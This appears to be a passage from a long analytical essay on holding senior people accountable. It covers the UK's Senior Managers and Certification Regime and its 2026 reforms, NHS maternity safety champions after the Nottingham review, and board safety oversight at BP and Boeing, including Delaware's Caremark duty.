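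Firms' conduct is a better test of the regime than their opinions of it. By law, a firm must notify the regulator if it gives someone a written warning, suspends or dismisses them, or cuts their pay for breaking the conduct rules. In about four and a half years, the PRA received 16 such notifications about senior managers, at a time when firms had some 7,850 senior management functions filled. The PRA called the number "modest". It may be low because senior managers behaved very well, but 94% of firms had also said that the regime made it easier, at least occasionally, to hold individuals to account, and most had apparently seldom done so formally.

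The survey is more persuasive where firms had a reason to complain. Half said the regime had made the industry more risk-averse, but 83% had not found senior posts harder to fill because of it. This partly answers the old worry that personal liability would deter good candidates, although a few firms said fewer people were now willing to become non-executives. Most respondents also thought individual accountability complemented the board's collective responsibility, and the PRA found no trend towards boards splitting into directors with and without personal liability.

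Three years into the regime, the FCA's *Senior Managers and Certification Regime Banking Stocktake Report* (2019) had reached similar conclusions from weaker evidence. The FCA interviewed 45 people at 15 firms, along with trade bodies and regulators, and did not check their answers against documents. Senior managers could explain what they were accountable for, but many were unsure what "reasonable steps" meant in their own business and wanted the FCA to tell them. The FCA declined to give a complete list, saying a list could not cover every situation and would not be helpful. Many firms could not explain what a breach of the conduct rules would look like in their business, which may partly explain why they reported so few breaches.

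Some outside evidence comes from the Banking Standards Board, an industry-funded body that surveyed bank staff every year. The share who agreed that their senior leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong, rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. Staff have less reason than their employers to give a regulator a favourable account. But the regime began in 2016, so that year's figure is not a true baseline, and the mix of firms in the survey changed over the period. Banks were also changing their cultures for other reasons, including past scandals and new rules on pay. The rise is encouraging, but the regime may have caused only part of it or none. A stronger test would compare similar firms inside and outside the regime, which the staggered start dates for banks, insurers and smaller firms would have made possible.

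### The 2026 reforms

In July 2025 the government set out to halve the regime's regulatory burden, and the FCA and PRA shared the aim. All three published their decisions on 22 April 2026.

The changes that the regulators could make to their own rules immediately are small. The FCA's *Senior Managers and Certification Regime review* (2026) lists adjustments to criminal record checks, references, responsibilities maps and the size at which firms face stricter requirements. Most took effect on 24 April. The PRA's *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (2026) relaxes the "12-week rule", under which someone can fill an unexpected vacancy without approval. The firm used to need the regulators' decision within 12 weeks, but now it only has to apply by then. In exchange, the stand-in must obey the conduct rules for senior managers. Firms asked for up to 26 weeks, but the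 PRA refused because it feared they would stop planning for succession. The PRA has also cut its median time to decide an application from 62 days to 28.

Larger changes need an Act of Parliament. In HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), the government proposes to let firms fill some senior posts by notifying the regulators, without prior approval. It would also take the certification regime out of legislation. That regime requires firms to certify every year that staff below senior-manager level who could do serious harm are fit and proper. Several firms told the Treasury that the certificate had become a formality. They may be right, but firms that pay for the checks were bound to criticise them. A small minority of respondents argued that certification maintained a habit of accountability among less senior staff.

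Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026) covers the resulting Financial Services and Markets Bill, which reached the House of Lords on 19 May 2026 and was at committee stage in early July. The Bill mostly removes detail from legislation and lets the regulators decide what replaces it, so its practical effect depends on rules they have not yet consulted on.

The Bill would keep the core of the regime. A manager appointed by notification would still be a senior manager with the same obligations, and would still be judged on whether they took reasonable steps. The statement of responsibilities deserves more attention than it has received, because the Bill would repeal the statutory requirement for one and let the regulators decide its form. The case against Abarca rested on that document. Shorter statements would do no harm, but vague ones would again make it difficult to work out who was in charge.

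### Australia's banks and England's water companies

Australia has taken the idea further with its Financial Accountability Regime, which replaced an earlier scheme for bank executives. The regime has applied to banks since March 2024 and to insurers and pension trustees since March 2025. Firms must make a senior executive responsible for each product or group of products from end to end, including design, sale, upkeep and compensating customers if it goes wrong. This requirement came from a royal commission into misconduct in Australian finance.

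British firms divide responsibility mainly by function, so different executives may be responsible for designing a bad loan, selling it and handling the complaints, and each can say they did their own part reasonably. The Australian product owner cannot point to colleagues in this way, and being responsible for the cost of putting things right is a reason to read the complaints. Australia's sanctions on individuals are milder in that Parliament decided against direct fines for executives who fail in their accountability duties, although regulators can disqualify them and firms must cut their deferred pay. It is too early to judge the results, because TSB's failure took five years to produce a fine and the Australian regime is half that age.

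In England, the Independent Water Commission, chaired by Sir Jon Cunliffe, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, recommended in July 2025 a comparable regime for senior managers of water companies. The case for one is arguably stronger than in banking, because households cannot change their water company and a fine on the company does not deter a manager who expects to leave before the sewage works fails. But the recommendation binds nobody until Parliament legislates, and there are no cases yet to learn from.

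### Models that a manager cannot inspect

Banks increasingly use AI systems bought from other companies, and the responsible manager usually cannot see how a system was trained or why it gives a particular answer. In July 2026, the Mills Review, an inquiry for the FCA into AI in retail finance, examined what this means for the regime. According to Simmons & Simmons, nobody who responded to the review argued for a different model of accountability. The review saw the regime as a check on firms that might otherwise treat regulatory fines as a cost of growth, but found that it comes under strain as systems act more independently. A bank may have people monitoring a system within set limits and still find it hard to show that they had meaningful control. The accountable manager would be easy to identify, but would struggle to influence what the system does or to prove having taken reasonable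 steps.

The review called for more guidance from the regulator on what counts as reasonable steps. The House of Commons Treasury Committee had already asked for guidance on how the regime applies to AI. Managers made much the same request in 2019, but the FCA refused to give a full list. It had a good reason, as Abarca's case shows. He would have done well on such a list, because he had a letter from his supplier, a signed attestation and a grid of assurance questions with the evidence filed in a virtual data room. But he did not read the supplier's letter sceptically.

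But leaving the standard open can also cause problems. Managers who cannot tell what a regulator will expect may reject useful systems, or may collect paperwork from the supplier and hope it is enough. Worked examples could avoid both problems better than a list. The PRA's guidance already contains one about a firm that fails to monitor an outsourced service, and the regulators could write others about AI.

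If a lender wanted to use a supplier's model to decide which customers in arrears should get more time to pay, the TSB decision suggests that the responsible manager could not simply accept the supplier's word that the model is fair. Even without access to the model's inner workings, she could run it on 5,000 past cases, compare the results for vulnerable customers with those for other customers, require notice of every update so that her team can repeat the test, and keep staff who can take over if the model fails.

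The tests could still miss serious mistakes. If the model makes one in every 10,000 cases, a trial on 5,000 cases has about a 60% chance of missing the problem. A larger trial would be less likely to miss it but would cost more. How large the trial should be depends on how much a wrong decision would harm the customer and how easily staff could reverse it. A manager deciding this today has to guess whether a regulator will later agree.

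## Maternity safety champions on hospital boards in England

The government first asked English hospitals to put a maternity safety champion on their boards in 2016, six years before the FCA asked financial firms for a Consumer Duty champion. NHS trusts, the public bodies that run the hospitals, have unitary boards, as British companies do. But trusts have no shareholders, so their directors don't have to justify spending on safer births to investors. If trust boards still overlook serious harm, a conflict between customers and owners can't fully explain why boards overlook it.

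### From the ward to the board

The role followed Bill Kirkup's investigation into maternity care at Morecambe Bay in north-west England, completed in 2015. NHS England's *Enhancing board oversight* (2021) traces the champion to a 2016 government plan, which said that senior managers would want one to ensure "unfettered communication from 'floor-to-board'". NHS Improvement's *A guide to support maternity safety champions* (2018) then set out the job in more detail. Later that year, Dunkley-Bent (2018), in *Maternity safety champions*, explained that a midwife and an obstetrician would support the board's champion. She added that understanding the role's effect would require evaluation.

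At first the champion could be an executive, such as the chief nurse. A chief nurse knows the service well but may also be responsible for the midwives whose work the champion has to question in front of the board. In December 2020, Donna Ockenden, a senior midwife, published the first findings of her review of maternity care at Shrewsbury and Telford. NHS England, which leads the health service, responded by telling trusts with an executive champion to appoint a non-executive as well.

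Royal United Hospitals Bath's *Safety Champions* page, for example, lists two champions on the board, the chief nurse and a non-executive. Their counterparts on the wards are the director of midwifery, a consultant obstetrician and a senior neonatal nurse.

NHS England's *Role descriptor for the non-exec board safety champion* explains how the pair should work. They meet the ward champions every month, and they draw on feedback from staff and families as well as figures on outcomes. From January 2021 they were to update the board monthly, using a dashboard that covers at least:

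- every serious incident in maternity and neonatal care, and every incident that caused moderate harm or worse;
- progress towards national targets on stillbirth, brain injury, premature birth and the deaths of mothers and newborns;
- whether staffing is safe;
- concerns raised by coroners, regulators and other outside bodies.

They should also check that the trust investigates incidents properly, is honest with families and acts on what it learns. The Sherwood Forest Hospitals trust's plan for the role, *Board Safety Champions* (2021), adds regular walks around the wards and attendance at staff safety meetings.

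In the other champion roles, a non-executive usually learns only what managers choose to pass on. Under this design, a midwife who thinks the night shift is unsafe can go straight to a director, who can check the monthly figures against what staff have said. But the role is a lot of work for a part-time board member. NHS England said that champions should have protected time but did not say how many hours.

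### Eighteen champions become five

Maternity was one of many subjects with a champion. After a high-profile failure in the health service, reviewers often recommended that every board name a non-executive for the subject concerned, and some of these posts then ran for more than a decade without review. In December 2021, NHS England counted 18 such posts, which would be three each on a board with six non-executives. They covered subjects as different as hip fractures, resuscitation, procurement and cybersecurity.

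NHS England advised trusts to move 13 of the 18 subjects to board committees. It thought trusts no longer had enough non-executives to do all the jobs well, and that many posts lacked a job description, which made their effect hard to measure. It also worried about "false assurance" among the other directors, who might leave a subject to its champion, and about champions losing their independence by getting too involved in running services. A committee would leave a record of what it had discussed and requested.

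NHS England kept five roles, which cover maternity safety, staff wellbeing, speaking up about concerns, disciplinary cases against doctors, and security. The law requires the last two, at least in some trusts. The guidance was optional, so a trust could keep any other champion it found useful.

NHS England, the body in charge of the system, was repeating an old objection when it warned of false assurance, which is that naming one director lets the others relax. It published no evidence that this had happened. It had also developed the policy with a group of trust chairs, who had to fill all these posts and so had a reason to want fewer of them. If a champion for resuscitation makes other directors complacent, a champion for maternity presumably can too. NHS England answered that some subjects still needed an individual to drive change. It allowed the chair of a trust's quality and safety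 committee to be the maternity champion, which would reduce the risk, and promised a national review of the role's effectiveness in two or three years.

### What champions told researchers

NIHR Greater Manchester PSRC's *NEDs for Safety* is the best account of the job from the people doing it. Natalie Armstrong led the study, and the National Institute for Health and Care Research (NIHR) funded it. Her team analysed national policy documents to see what the authorities expected of non-executive director (NED) champions, then interviewed 20 of them from across England, with and without clinical backgrounds.

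The researchers found that policy documents confidently presented the champion as an independent agent of change who would prompt the board to scrutinise maternity care. The champions agreed that the role mattered, but said they lacked the resources, clarity and support to match their extensive responsibilities. They were unsure how far the role extended and felt that nobody had given much thought to the time it would take. As a result, champions did different work at different trusts.

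Many champions said they fell back on their own knowledge and judgement. This is fine for a retired obstetrician, who can ask why a ward's fetal monitoring results look odd, but a retired accountant might have to accept whatever explanation she got. Participants also said that these differences in background, and differences in culture between trusts, left some champions better supported and better placed to do the job than others.

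These complaints are believable, and they fit the role descriptor, which has a long list of duties and no estimate of the hours. However, 20 interviews can't show how common each problem is, and people who have struggled in a job may blame its design. The researchers interviewed only champions, and not midwives who had tried to get a concern to the board and could have said whether the champion helped. They also did not measure whether care became safer. The team has also written an opinion article for the BMJ, a medical journal, titled "Strengthening board oversight of maternity safety: do non-executive champions help or hinder?"

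### What boards did with the figures

The Joint Policy Unit of Sands and Tommy's, two charities that work to prevent the deaths of babies, reviewed the public board papers and minutes of seven trusts. It published its review after August 2023, more than two and a half years after the non-executive champions were due to start reporting monthly.

According to Tommy's, some boards did not receive the key measures that NHS England recommends. Others received a lot of information that was hard to digest, with too little analysis to show whether a service was getting worse. The unit wrote that boards too often appeared to "seek comfort from reports" when they should have been encouraging staff to be open about problems. Sands's summary was that maternity had become more visible at board level, but without "meaningful engagement".

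The missing analysis matters because the worst outcomes are rare. Suppose a hospital expects 20 stillbirths a year. By chance alone, it will have three or more in about one month out of four. If worse care raises the expected number to 30, this will happen in a little under half of all months. A director who sees three stillbirths on a monthly dashboard therefore can't tell whether care has deteriorated. She would need several years of figures, a comparison with similar hospitals, and someone to explain whether better care could have prevented each death.

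Patient Safety Learning's *Indigestible and illegible*, an article about the same review, says that maternity was often a regular item at board meetings. Keeping a subject on the agenda is a champion's basic task, so the role, or something else, had achieved that much. But the directors were discussing maternity without finding out whether it was safe. Seven trusts are a small sample, and minutes omit much of what people say, but a trust that had a better discussion would have had good reason to record it.

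The charities also criticised the maternity incentive scheme, which rewards trusts for showing they have met ten "safety actions". They wanted a review of whether it encourages boards to put "financial certainty and reputation management" ahead of learning. The ninth action refers to the board's safety champion, so having one can help a trust qualify. The champion is also supposed to challenge the trust's evidence that it has met the actions. If the champion finds that evidence weak, the trust may lose money, so the scheme gives the champion's colleagues a reason to want less scrutiny.

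### The Nottingham findings

In June 2026, Ockenden published a second, much larger review, covering maternity care at Nottingham University Hospitals. James Titcombe, head of Patient Safety Watch, reports that she found potentially avoidable harm to 444 women and 76 babies between 2012 and 2025. Independent Maternity Review's *Final Report of the Independent Review* (2026) is based on more than 2,500 family cases, and over 830 current and former staff took part.

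Reviewers graded the care in each case from 0 to 3. Grade 2 meant that better care might have changed the outcome, and grade 3 meant that it would reasonably be expected to have changed it. Coates-Walker and Mills (2026) report in their legal commentary, *The Nottingham Ockenden report (2026)*, that 21% of maternity cases were graded 2 or 3.

Cooper (2026), in *Ockenden Review Into Nottingham Maternity Services Published*, dates the first signs of risk to 2007. Between 2015 and 2022 the trust commissioned six external reviews of its maternity culture and governance. According to the Florence Nightingale Foundation, a charity for nurses and midwives, all six were critical and none led to lasting change.

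Accounts of how much the board knew seem to conflict. The Week's *‘Abysmally inadequate’ maternity care laid bare in Nottingham* reports that the board and other leaders had known for over a decade that the service was failing, but had "sidelined or ignored" the problems. The Florence Nightingale Foundation reports that board members did not consistently hear about significant issues, and that senior midwives had no direct access to them. These accounts can both be true, because directors may have known in general that maternity was in trouble while hearing little about particular deaths, and a general worry is easier to put off. Coates-Walker and Mills describe a gap between the assurances that leaders received and what families and staff were experiencing. The Chartered Governance Institute, the professional body for company secretaries, calls this reassurance in place of assurance in *Ockenden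 review holds governance lessons for boards across the NHS*.

A champion with access to the wards is supposed to close that gap, but this would have been difficult at Nottingham. The trust had five directors of midwifery between 2017 and 2021, including three temporary ones within six months, so the champion's main contact on the wards would have kept changing. Between 38% and 44% of staff said they had seen or experienced bullying. The trust's service for staff who wanted to speak up did not work effectively for much of the period. NHS England also recommends a champion for speaking up.

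Even so, Nottingham is not a fair test of the champion role. The government did not ask for a champion on the board until 2016, and the non-executive champion started in early 2021 at the earliest, so she was in place for at most about a third of the period Ockenden examined. A single total for 2012 to 2025 can't show whether harm became less common after she started. Other things were changing too. Since 2022 the trust has had a new chief executive, a new chair and a permanent director of midwifery, and Ockenden's team was already at work.

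Researchers also have no similar group of hospitals without a non-executive champion to compare, because NHS England recommended the role to every trust with a maternity service at the same time, as the FCA did with financial firms. National trends don't help much either. Baroness Amos, who chaired a separate national investigation in 2026, noted that stillbirths and newborn deaths are close to their lowest recorded levels but have improved little since 2020. Coates-Walker and Mills put deaths among mothers at a 20-year high. Staffing, poverty and mothers' health affect all these figures, and a pandemic began in the same year that NHS England added the non-executives.

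The Nottingham case does show that national guidance calling for a champion was in place for nine of those years and did not make the board act. Neither Coates-Walker and Mills nor the Florence Nightingale Foundation mentions a champion in their accounts of the board's failings. If Nottingham's champion had raised the alarm and the other directors had overruled her, that would probably have been a prominent part of those accounts.

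### The Amos investigation

*Independent Investigation into Maternity and Neonatal Services in England*, Amos's final report for the National Maternity and Neonatal Investigation, followed Ockenden's within days. Ministers had asked Amos to find out why avoidable harm continued after hundreds of earlier recommendations. Her team visited 12 trusts, met more than 450 families and heard from over 9,000 staff.

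Two weeks later, Amos told MPs that hospital leaders varied in how well they understood what was happening in their own trusts (Health and Social Care Committee, *Maternity Reviews*, transcript, 2026). At Oxford, her team felt that the leadership did not understand the challenges it faced and was not listening enough to women and families. She added that the trust had since apologised and was making significant efforts to improve. This evidence is broader than Ockenden's but shallower, because the team spent only two or three days at each trust.

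Amos also said that boards could not depend on their regulator. Trust boards use the judgements of the Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals, to decide what needs fixing. Amos said the commission lacked expertise in maternity and applied different standards in different regions. It had identified seven significant safety failures at one trust, including women leaving without an assessment, and still rated the trust "good". A champion who relied on that rating would have had official grounds to reassure her colleagues.

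Amos wanted boards to treat listening to women as "safety-critical", which she thought would change what data they collect, how often they discuss it and how they look for trends. At present, a complaint that nobody listened can be filed under customer experience, but it belongs with the serious incidents if the woman was reporting that her baby had stopped moving.

Kirkup, whose work at Morecambe Bay had led to the first champions, resigned as an adviser on her report shortly before publication. He objected that the final version left out concerns about staff pursuing "normal birth" (birth without medical intervention) at the expense of safety. His objection concerns clinical practice and does not affect what she found about boards.

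### A specialist, a commissioner and two executives

Ockenden set out 18 immediate actions for hospitals across England, grouped under eight headings, according to Clyde & Co's *The Ockenden Report* (2026). The Florence Nightingale Foundation reports that she also recommended a maternity specialist at board level in every trust. A specialist would not have to rely on managers to interpret a dashboard, a problem that many champions described to Armstrong's team. The specialist could also give midwives the direct access to the board that they lacked in Nottingham.

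But the Nottingham trust already had expert opinion. It had paid for six external reviews and did not act on them effectively, so another expert with a seat near the board might have fared no better. Much depends on what the specialist could do if the board ignored her, such as stopping admissions to an understaffed unit or going to the regulator. Adding the role also risks repeating the pattern that NHS England tried to end in 2021, in which every inquiry added another named person to the board.

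Amos proposed a statutory Maternity and Neonatal Commissioner outside the trusts, who would answer to Parliament and lead a redesign of the service around minimum national safety standards. The commissioner would not depend on any one board for information or reappointment, but would be much further from the wards than a champion.

Amos told MPs that by mid-July the government had accepted the proposal for a commissioner. The government also promised to extend Martha's Rule, which lets patients and families ask for an urgent second opinion, to all maternity units. It promised to create powers to make NHS staff cooperate with future maternity investigations. A national taskforce would consider both reports, with a full response due in September 2026, according to NHS Lancashire and South Cumbria ICB's *Publication of the Independent Review of Maternity Services at Nottingham University Hospitals*.

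NHS England moved faster, and its chief executive, Sir Jim Mackey, sent trust boards a ten-point plan, which Titcombe summarises. The plan includes compulsory audits of how units assess women who call or come in with a concern, stronger board oversight, and joint accountability at board level for the medical director and the chief nurse. Joint accountability goes further than appointing a champion, because these two executives run the services and can change a staffing rota, while a non-executive can only ask about it.

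Doctors and midwives disagree about some of the most important decisions in a birth, such as when to intervene. If two executives are jointly accountable and a baby dies after such a disagreement, each can blame the other's staff. Titcombe also doesn't mention any personal penalty of the kind that senior bankers face. When the Care Quality Commission prosecuted the Nottingham trust over the care of three mothers and their babies, the trust pleaded guilty in February 2025 and had to pay £1,667,944 from its budget for treating patients.

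## Board safety committees at BP and Boeing

When NHS England moved 13 subjects from individual champions to board committees in 2021, it expected the committees to record what they discussed and requested. The oil company BP had run a committee of this kind for years when its refinery at Texas City, near Houston, exploded on 23 March 2005. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) reports that the explosion killed 15 people and injured 180.

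The Chemical Safety Board is a federal agency that investigates industrial accidents and makes recommendations. Workers were starting up a unit when a distillation tower overfilled. Its relief valves opened and sent flammable liquid into a drum and stack that vented straight into the air. These overfilled too, and the escaping liquid and gas caught fire and exploded.

### What BP's committee heard

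At the agency's urging, BP set up and paid for an independent 11-member panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state. *The Report of the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel* (Baker, Bowman and colleagues, 2007) covers all five of BP's American refineries. Under its charter, the panel could not apportion blame for the explosion, but it did obtain the annual safety reports that managers had given the board's Environment and Ethics Assurance Committee for 1999 to 2005.

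The reports contained plenty of warnings:

- For 2000, managers described three serious incidents at the Grangemouth complex in Scotland and listed process safety among three key risks.
- For 2001, they reported a major shutdown at Texas City caused by the condition of the plant, and called equipment failure a continuing "high risk issue".
- For 2002, they admitted that no division had finished all the repairs and changes arising from its own accident investigations.
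- For 2003, they mentioned a fire at Texas City early in 2004 and said that BP's units were applying its process safety standard inconsistently.
- For 2004, they saw no material improvement in the widespread tolerance of people breaking basic safety rules.

Process safety means keeping dangerous materials and energy inside the equipment by preventing leaks, corrosion and excess pressure. Personal safety concerns accidents such as falls and vehicle collisions, which usually hurt one worker at a time. BP's personal injury rates were falling, and the company took this as a sign that its refineries were controlling process risks too.

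Injury rates and the risk of a major accident can easily move in opposite directions. Suppose a refinery has 20 minor injuries a year and a 1 in 50 annual chance of a major explosion. Managers run a good campaign about handrails and driving but postpone inspections. Injuries fall to 10 a year, while the chance of an explosion doubles to 1 in 25. There is still about an 82% chance that nothing explodes over the next five years, in which case the committee sees only the drop in injuries.

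In the 2002 report, managers promised better figures and said they would monitor overdue inspections and "loss of containment", meaning leaks from equipment. Neither measure appeared in any later report that Baker's panel saw. From 2002 to 2004, leaks increased at the Toledo refinery and overdue inspections increased at Whiting, in Indiana. Reports from Texas City described a plant in worsening condition. BP combined the figures as they moved up the company, so a committee would have had to ask for the figures for a single refinery.

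The 2003 report did include one encouraging figure on process safety, a drop in major equipment-integrity incidents across BP from 63 to 37. Baker's panel objected that process accidents are too rare for year-to-year trends to mean much. This is right for explosions, but chance alone would seldom produce a drop this large. Underreporting is a more serious problem, because the count depended on people reporting incidents and the panel thought BP's system probably led them to report too few. The company-wide total could also improve while safety at Toledo got worse.

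Carolyn Merritt, who chaired the Chemical Safety Board, said that BP's executives and board "either did not get, or failed to respond to" process safety audits and information about risk, according to Claims Journal (2007). The annual reports show that the board committee did not get enough detail to compare refineries, but did get repeated notice that managers' remedies were not working. A director without training in chemical engineering can still ask why last year's plan failed when the same weakness appears for a third year.

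It is harder to say what the directors asked, because Baker's panel had no direct contact with the board and saw only parts of some committee minutes. The panel found that the board had monitored safety using the information that managers presented, but had not ensured, "as a best practice", that managers put an effective process safety system in place. It made no finding that the directors had broken the law.

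BP's own investigation traced the problems no higher than the Texas City refinery's management, according to EHS Today's *Anatomy of a Tragedy*. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board went further and found that BP's chief executive and board "did not exercise effective safety oversight", in a passage reproduced in its *Recommendations Status Change Summary*. Executives had told the refinery to cut its 2005 spending by a further 25%, after three major accidents there in 2004. Pitcher (2007) reports that BP "strongly disagreed" with the agency's conclusion about the company's safety culture.

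BP's rules for its chief executive may have made such a cut easier to defend. The board told him to consider how the safety consequences of his actions would affect "long-term shareholder value". A separate rule forbade unsafe conditions for workers, so injury also counted in its own right. But a manager weighing an expensive repair against a remote chance of disaster could treat the choice as another investment decision, and the committee lacked a good measure of the risk to challenge him with.

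### A monitor and a missing expert

Baker's panel wanted the board to monitor refinery safety directly and to hire an independent monitor for at least five years. The monitor would report annually to the board on BP's progress with the panel's recommendations, and the board would report publicly. The panel also asked for indicators that could give warning before an accident, alongside counts of past accidents.

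These recommendations addressed different failures. Better measures help a committee that is looking at the wrong numbers, and a monitor helps one that relies on managers to assess their own work. BP's auditors had often focused more on whether the required systems existed than on whether they made the refineries safer. Such audits provide poor assurance, because a plant can have an inspection programme and still have hundreds of overdue inspections.

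In March 2007, the Chemical Safety Board noted that no BP director had designated responsibility for health and safety, or any background in refinery operations or process safety. It called on BP to appoint an additional non-executive director with professional experience in both fields, and to put that person on the safety committee.

BP agreed with the aim but chose its own way to meet it. It added several directors with relevant backgrounds and hired an outside expert in refinery process safety to advise the committee, which it had reconstituted in 2006 as the Safety, Ethics and Environment Assurance Committee. The committee also began regularly reviewing a range of warning measures. In May 2016, more than nine years after making the request, the agency closed it as an "acceptable alternative action".

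An adviser can supply knowledge, but a director can vote, propose a motion and speak to colleagues after the adviser has left. But if only one of a dozen directors had been a refinery specialist, the others might have left the subject to that person. Several directors with a broader understanding of safety could be better than one specialist, provided that someone on the committee can tell when a technical answer is wrong.

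### Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, gas escaped from BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, killing 11 workers. BP was in charge of the well, and another company, Transocean, owned the rig. The well leaked oil into the sea for 87 days.

The safety committee had existed throughout, and its remit covered BP's businesses. The oversight added after Texas City was stronger but narrower, and did not include checking offshore wells. Baker's panel was chartered to examine five American refineries, so the monitor it recommended would follow progress at refineries. The Chemical Safety Board had also asked for a director who knew refining, and the outside expert advised on BP's refining and marketing business.

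The lessons from refineries also applied to drilling rigs. A blowout is a process safety accident, so it is as useful to ask on a rig as in a refinery whether injury rates reveal the risk of an explosion. BP had spent the five years before the Deepwater Horizon explosion learning that a good injury record could coexist with a serious danger of explosion. On the day the rig exploded, managers from BP and Transocean were visiting it, partly to recognise its seven years without an injury serious enough for a worker to need time off.

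Afterwards the board formed a separate committee to oversee BP's response in the Gulf and replaced the chief executive, Tony Hayward, with Bob Dudley. Dudley created a central safety division whose staff worked inside the operating businesses and had authority to intervene. In November 2010 Frank Bowman joined the board as a non-executive and became a member of its safety committee. He had run the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme and served on Baker's 11-member panel.

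His appointment gave the committee a member with experience judging complex and dangerous machinery, who had already seen how BP misread its own figures. It came more than three years after the Chemical Safety Board asked for an expert director. The safety division probably mattered at least as much, since it could intervene in an operation without waiting for a quarterly meeting. Because BP made these changes within months of each other and under heavy outside pressure, the effect of the board's changes is hard to separate from everything else.

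The chair of BP's safety committee stayed on the board, although a substantial minority of shareholders voted against him in 2011. The Chemical Safety Board's 2016 summary, which explains why BP's response to Texas City was acceptable, does not mention Deepwater Horizon. That omission is defensible for a recommendation about refineries, but it leaves open whether the improved committee could recognise the same kind of danger elsewhere in the company.

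### What Delaware asks of directors

Boeing had no board committee devoted to aircraft safety when two of its 737 MAX aircraft crashed. A Lion Air flight crashed into the sea off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in March 2019, killing 157. On both flights, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor. Regulators grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months.

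Boeing is incorporated in Delaware, so Delaware law governs its directors' duties. Shareholders who think directors have damaged the company can sue them on its behalf, which is called a derivative suit. Any money recovered goes to the company, so bereaved families have to bring their own claims.

The relevant duty is named after Caremark, a healthcare company whose directors were sued over illegal payments to doctors. In 1996 the Delaware Court of Chancery held that directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has a system that brings them important information. The judge, William Allen, warned that a claim for breach of this duty was "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win.

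Directors breach the duty if they completely fail to set up a reporting system, or if they have one but consciously fail to monitor it, for instance by ignoring clear warnings, or "red flags". In either case, the shareholder has to show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were not doing their job. Carelessness is not enough, and Delaware lets companies excuse directors from paying damages for it. This makes a claim much harder to prove than one under Britain's reasonable steps test.

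Bad faith is hard to prove because it concerns what directors knew and intended, and most of the evidence is inside the company. Before suing, shareholders usually demand board papers under section 220 of Delaware's company law. They must then persuade a judge that the papers support their case strongly enough for it to proceed. Normally they must also persuade the judge that too many directors face a real risk of liability for the board to decide fairly whether the company should sue. Most claims fail at this stage, before anyone has questioned a director under oath.

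In 2015, listeria in ice cream from Blue Bell, a Texas manufacturer, made people ill and killed three. The company had to recall everything it made. In *Marchand v. Barnhill*, decided in June 2019, the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder's claim against its directors go ahead. The board had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss food safety and no rule requiring managers to report problems. Managers had received alarming test results, but the board's minutes contained no sign that the directors had heard about them.

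Blue Bell pointed out that it had food safety manuals and that regulators inspected its factories. The court accepted that, but the directors' duty concerned the information that reached the board. Food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream, so the directors had to make a good-faith effort to monitor it themselves.

The Court of Chancery extended the duty of oversight to officers in January 2023, in a case about sexual harassment at McDonald's. It held that the company's former head of human resources had to gather information within his area and report red flags upwards. An officer in charge of safety therefore has a similar duty, although a shareholder must still prove bad faith. About five weeks later the court dismissed the claims against McDonald's directors because they had responded to the problem with outside consultants, new policies and training, and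 they could avoid liability even if that response failed.

### The Boeing ruling and the settlement

In September 2021 Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn allowed the main claim against Boeing's directors to proceed. Like Blue Bell's board, they had no committee specifically responsible for safety before the crashes and did not discuss it regularly. The audit committee handled risk in general but did not focus on aircraft safety. Managers decided what to tell the board, and employees' safety complaints had no established route to it.

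Zurn also found it plausible that the directors had ignored a red flag after the Lion Air crash, because they treated the crash largely as a publicity and legal problem. They later publicly claimed credit for monitoring that the minutes did not show. This supported the shareholders' argument that the directors had acted in bad faith, because it suggested they knew what oversight they should have carried out.

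Weinstein, Epstein and colleagues (2021), in *Boeing*, place the decision in a series of rulings after product-safety disasters in which independent directors faced possible personal liability. Shareholders have brought similar claims against Facebook's directors over privacy. Zurn was deciding whether the Boeing case could continue, so she took the shareholders' allegations as true. There was never a trial to establish what each director had known.

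The parties settled for $237.5 million, which Lieff Cabraser, a firm that represented the shareholders, calls the largest cash settlement of a Caremark claim in Delaware. Associated Press' *Judge OKs Boeing settlement with investors over 737 Max* reports that the directors' insurers would pay Boeing. Directors who expect insurance to cover a settlement have less to fear from it than its size suggests, although being a defendant for two years is unpleasant and bad for their reputation.

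Lincoln Daily News' *Boeing directors agree to $237.5 million settlement over 737 MAX safety* reports that Boeing also had to elect, within a year, another director with experience in aerospace, engineering or product safety oversight. Bloomberg Law's *Boeing Directors Agree to $237.5 Million 737 Max Settlement* adds that at least three directors would need such expertise and the chair would have to be independent. Boeing agreed to run a five-year programme with an ombudsperson, a neutral person who would hear safety concerns from employees who feared retaliation. The ombudsperson would also consider complaints about interference with employees who carry out checks for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator.

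The board had already created an Aerospace Safety Committee in August 2019 to oversee safety in the design, manufacture and operation of Boeing's products. In January 2021 the company made Michael Delaney its chief aerospace safety officer. Directors then had a regular place to discuss safety and a senior executive focused on it. Under the settlement, the ombudsperson reported to Delaney. That put a knowledgeable person in charge of complaints, but workers worried about retaliation might have trusted a direct line to the independent directors more.

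### Why a committee can satisfy a court too easily

*Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks* (2021), a CLS Blue Sky Blog summary of a law firm's analysis, describes the Boeing ruling as a reminder for directors to monitor mission-critical safety risks. It calls documenting that work in a form they can produce to shareholders "perhaps even more important for litigation purposes".

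It is sensible for directors to record their safety discussions, because a judge may infer from a lack of records that there were none. Records can also help an honest committee check a year later whether managers did what they promised. But a board gets legal credit for having a committee, a timetable and minutes well before anyone knows whether its questions have changed anything.

BP is an English company, so Delaware's oversight duty did not apply to its board. Even if it had, most of the criticisms in *Marchand* would not have applied to BP, which had a board committee receiving annual reports about process safety before Texas City. Managers also attached a plan to each problem. A shareholder could have argued that the repeated warnings were red flags. The directors would have replied that they had noted the risks and that managers were dealing with them, which would have made bad faith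 hard to show.

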